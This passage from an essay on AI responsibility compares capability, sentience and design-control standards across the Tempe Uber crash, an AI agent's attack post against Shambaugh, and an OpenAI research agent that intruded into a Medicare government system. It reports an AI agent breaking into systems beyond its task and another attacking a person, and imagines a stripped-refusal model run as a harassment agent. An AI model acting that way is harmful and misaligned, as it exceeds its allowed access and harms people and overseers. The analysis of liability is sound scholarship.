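Whether anyone at OpenAI is to blame for the intrusion depends on what they could have foreseen in June. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. OpenAI could reply that a research task had never ended this way before. That might excuse its staff for not predicting the breach, but running an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards was obviously risky. After the Hugging Face break-in,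 nobody at the company could have claimed to be surprised.

The delay is easier to judge because humans, not an AI system, decided to wait four weeks and then write to a public inbox. People at OpenAI knew by 12 August that their agent had entered a government system, and they could have telephoned.

### What each standard implies

| Case | Capability | Sentience | Design control | Who answered for it |
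|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez, and the managers who knew the risks | The same people, but not Uber as a company | Mainly Uber, and Vasquez to a lesser extent | Uber paid the family, and Vasquez received probation |
| Shambaugh, 2026 | The owner, and the agent if it can respond to moral reasons | The owner, and the agent only if it can also feel | Mainly the owner, with small shares for the software's developers and the model companies | The owner apologised anonymously |
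| Medicare, 2026 | People at OpenAI, and the agent if it can respond to moral reasons | People at OpenAI, but not the company, and the agent only if it can also feel | OpenAI | OpenAI apologised and faced no charges |

Under all the standards, some human is responsible in every case. The standards differ over whether the agent shares that responsibility and whether companies can be responsible. Under a strict reading of the sentience standard, Uber and OpenAI cannot be responsible because companies feel nothing, although defenders of the standard can still accept that a company should pay.

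### How the capability standard can excuse a maker

The car that killed Herzberg in Tempe was too crude to be blamed. Suppose Uber had instead used a car that could recognise pedestrians, explain what it owed them and act accordingly in almost every test, and that this car had killed her. Uber's decision to cut the crew would have been just as careless, but the company could have shared the blame with the car.

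Sharing would also change what it pays to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs \$30,000 a year and prevents an expected \$50,000 of harm, and that a court assigns a share $c$ of the responsibility to the car, which can't pay. The company saves money by installing the safeguard only if

$$(1 - c) \times 50{,}000 > 30{,}000$$

which means that $c$ must be below 40%. If the car became capable enough for courts to give it half the responsibility, the company would do better without the safeguard. The more impressive its product, the less reason it would have to make it safe.

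A defender of the capability standard can correctly answer that blame isn't a fixed quantity, as the example of the hired killer showed. The standard does no harm if it only adds a culprit. It does harm when people use it to divide a fixed amount of blame, as the mock juror did in blaming an AI agent for the deleted files and assigning no fault to the company.

### Why sentience settles so little

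Nobody can yet establish whether an AI system feels anything. If people had to answer that question before assigning responsibility, Shambaugh's claim against the agent could depend on a dispute between theories of consciousness. Véliz's burden of proof avoids this problem by letting people treat a system as unfeeling until someone shows otherwise. This works while hardly anyone thinks the evidence for sentience is strong. If experts became evenly divided, defendants would have every reason to hire those who thought the machine could suffer, and the outcome of a case might depend on which theory was popular at the time.

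A more basic weakness is that the standard can only rule out candidates for responsibility. Vasquez, the managers who cut the crew and the engineers who delayed the braking could all feel pain, so their sentience doesn't help decide how much each was to blame. Someone who accepts the standard still needs to know who controlled what.

### When control is thin or untraceable

Design control works well for the Medicare breach because one company held nearly all of it. Shambaugh's case is messier. Suppose five parties, including the owner, the model companies and the blog's host, each lacked a check that would have stopped the post one time in five. With all five checks in place, the chance of stopping it would have been

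$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Together, the missing checks would probably have prevented the post, but any one of them alone would have done so only 20% of the time. A court that asked whether each party's omission had probably caused the harm would therefore excuse all five.

Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that anyone in such a chain who receives something and chooses to act on it is responsible for that choice. A model company is responsible for accepting a request, the agent's builder for acting on the model's reply, and the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility". This correctly makes the owner the defendant in Shambaugh's case, and Ohio's bill would reach a similar result. But Burgess accepts that in systems with many parts it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person. He thinks the law could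 then extend responsibility to the agents themselves.

That last step is a mistake if it relieves the people involved of responsibility. The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh made it harder to trace, whatever the motive, by staying anonymous and switching between companies. If making an agent untraceable moved responsibility to it, people would have a reason to do so.

A developer can lose control of a model once others can copy it. Suppose a company publishes a model for anyone to download. One person removes its refusals, a second trains that version on angry forum posts, and a third runs the result as an agent that harasses people. The company can't recall the copies or see who has them, so the last thing it controlled was the decision to publish. It may be to blame for that decision if it could have foreseen how easily people would remove the refusals, but its responsibility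 for the harassment seems to weaken with each alteration. The second person may never learn that anyone was harassed.

Judging responsibility only by the control people actually had would also reward them for giving it up. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's duty of moral control avoids this problem by considering what control people ought to have had. But how much control they ought to have had is again a difficult question. For example, a model company could catch more misuse by reading everything its customers' agents do, but most customers would object for good reasons.

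### Using different standards for different purposes

Since each standard fails at something, one option is to give each a narrower job:

- **Payment** follows design control. Those who built or deployed the system compensate the victim, even if they were careful.
- **Blame** requires control and knowledge, and it falls on a program only if the program can respond to moral reasons. Someone who thinks blame also requires feeling can add that condition here without affecting anyone's compensation.
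- **Prevention** falls on whoever can now reduce the risk, including people who did nothing wrong.

The three cases would then come out like this:

| Case | Who pays | Who is to blame | Who must prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber | Vasquez, and the managers who left her to monitor the car alone | Uber and Arizona's regulators |
| Shambaugh | The owner, if anyone can identify them | The owner | The owner, the model companies and the sites that host agents' accounts |
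| Medicare | OpenAI | Those who ran the agent without the usual safeguards, and those who delayed the warning | OpenAI, Services Australia and parliament |

Separating prevention from blame makes prevention faster. When Uber resumed its road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the company, and Vasquez's case would not end for more than four years. Services Australia can likewise arrange for someone to read urgent warnings at night, although it wasn't to blame for the breach.

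The purposes can still conflict. The Australian review asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches, but also to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records. Suppose another company finds a similar breach, expects a \$10 million penalty if the government learns of it, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone else will notice. Staying silent has an expected cost of \$1 million, compared with \$10 million for reporting the breach. To make reporting the cheaper option, the government would have to reduce the penalty for companies that report to below \$1 million, or raise the penalty for those that hide a breach above \$100 million. Either change would base the penalty on the need for prevention, regardless of what the company deserves.

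The best objection to combining standards is what happened when they were combined in the Tempe case. Uber had the money and was the one to pay, as design control would recommend, and it settled in less than two weeks. Blame went to the person whose lapse was easiest to prove. Each decision was defensible by itself, but together they let the people with the most control leave the matter behind once the company had paid, while the person with the least control got a criminal record. A single standard of design control would at least have assigned payment and blame to the same people.

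Someone who favours combined rules can require that the inquiry into blame always continue after someone has paid, and that it cover everyone who might have to pay. The Safety Board's investigation was broad enough, since it examined the managers' decisions as well as Vasquez's, but the Board can't charge or fine anyone. Prosecutors can bring charges, but in Tempe they had a video of a driver looking down and no offence that fitted the decision to leave her alone in the car. The Australian "failure to prevent" offence would fit such a decision better, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm, only that the company had failed to take reasonable steps, such as putting a second person in the car.
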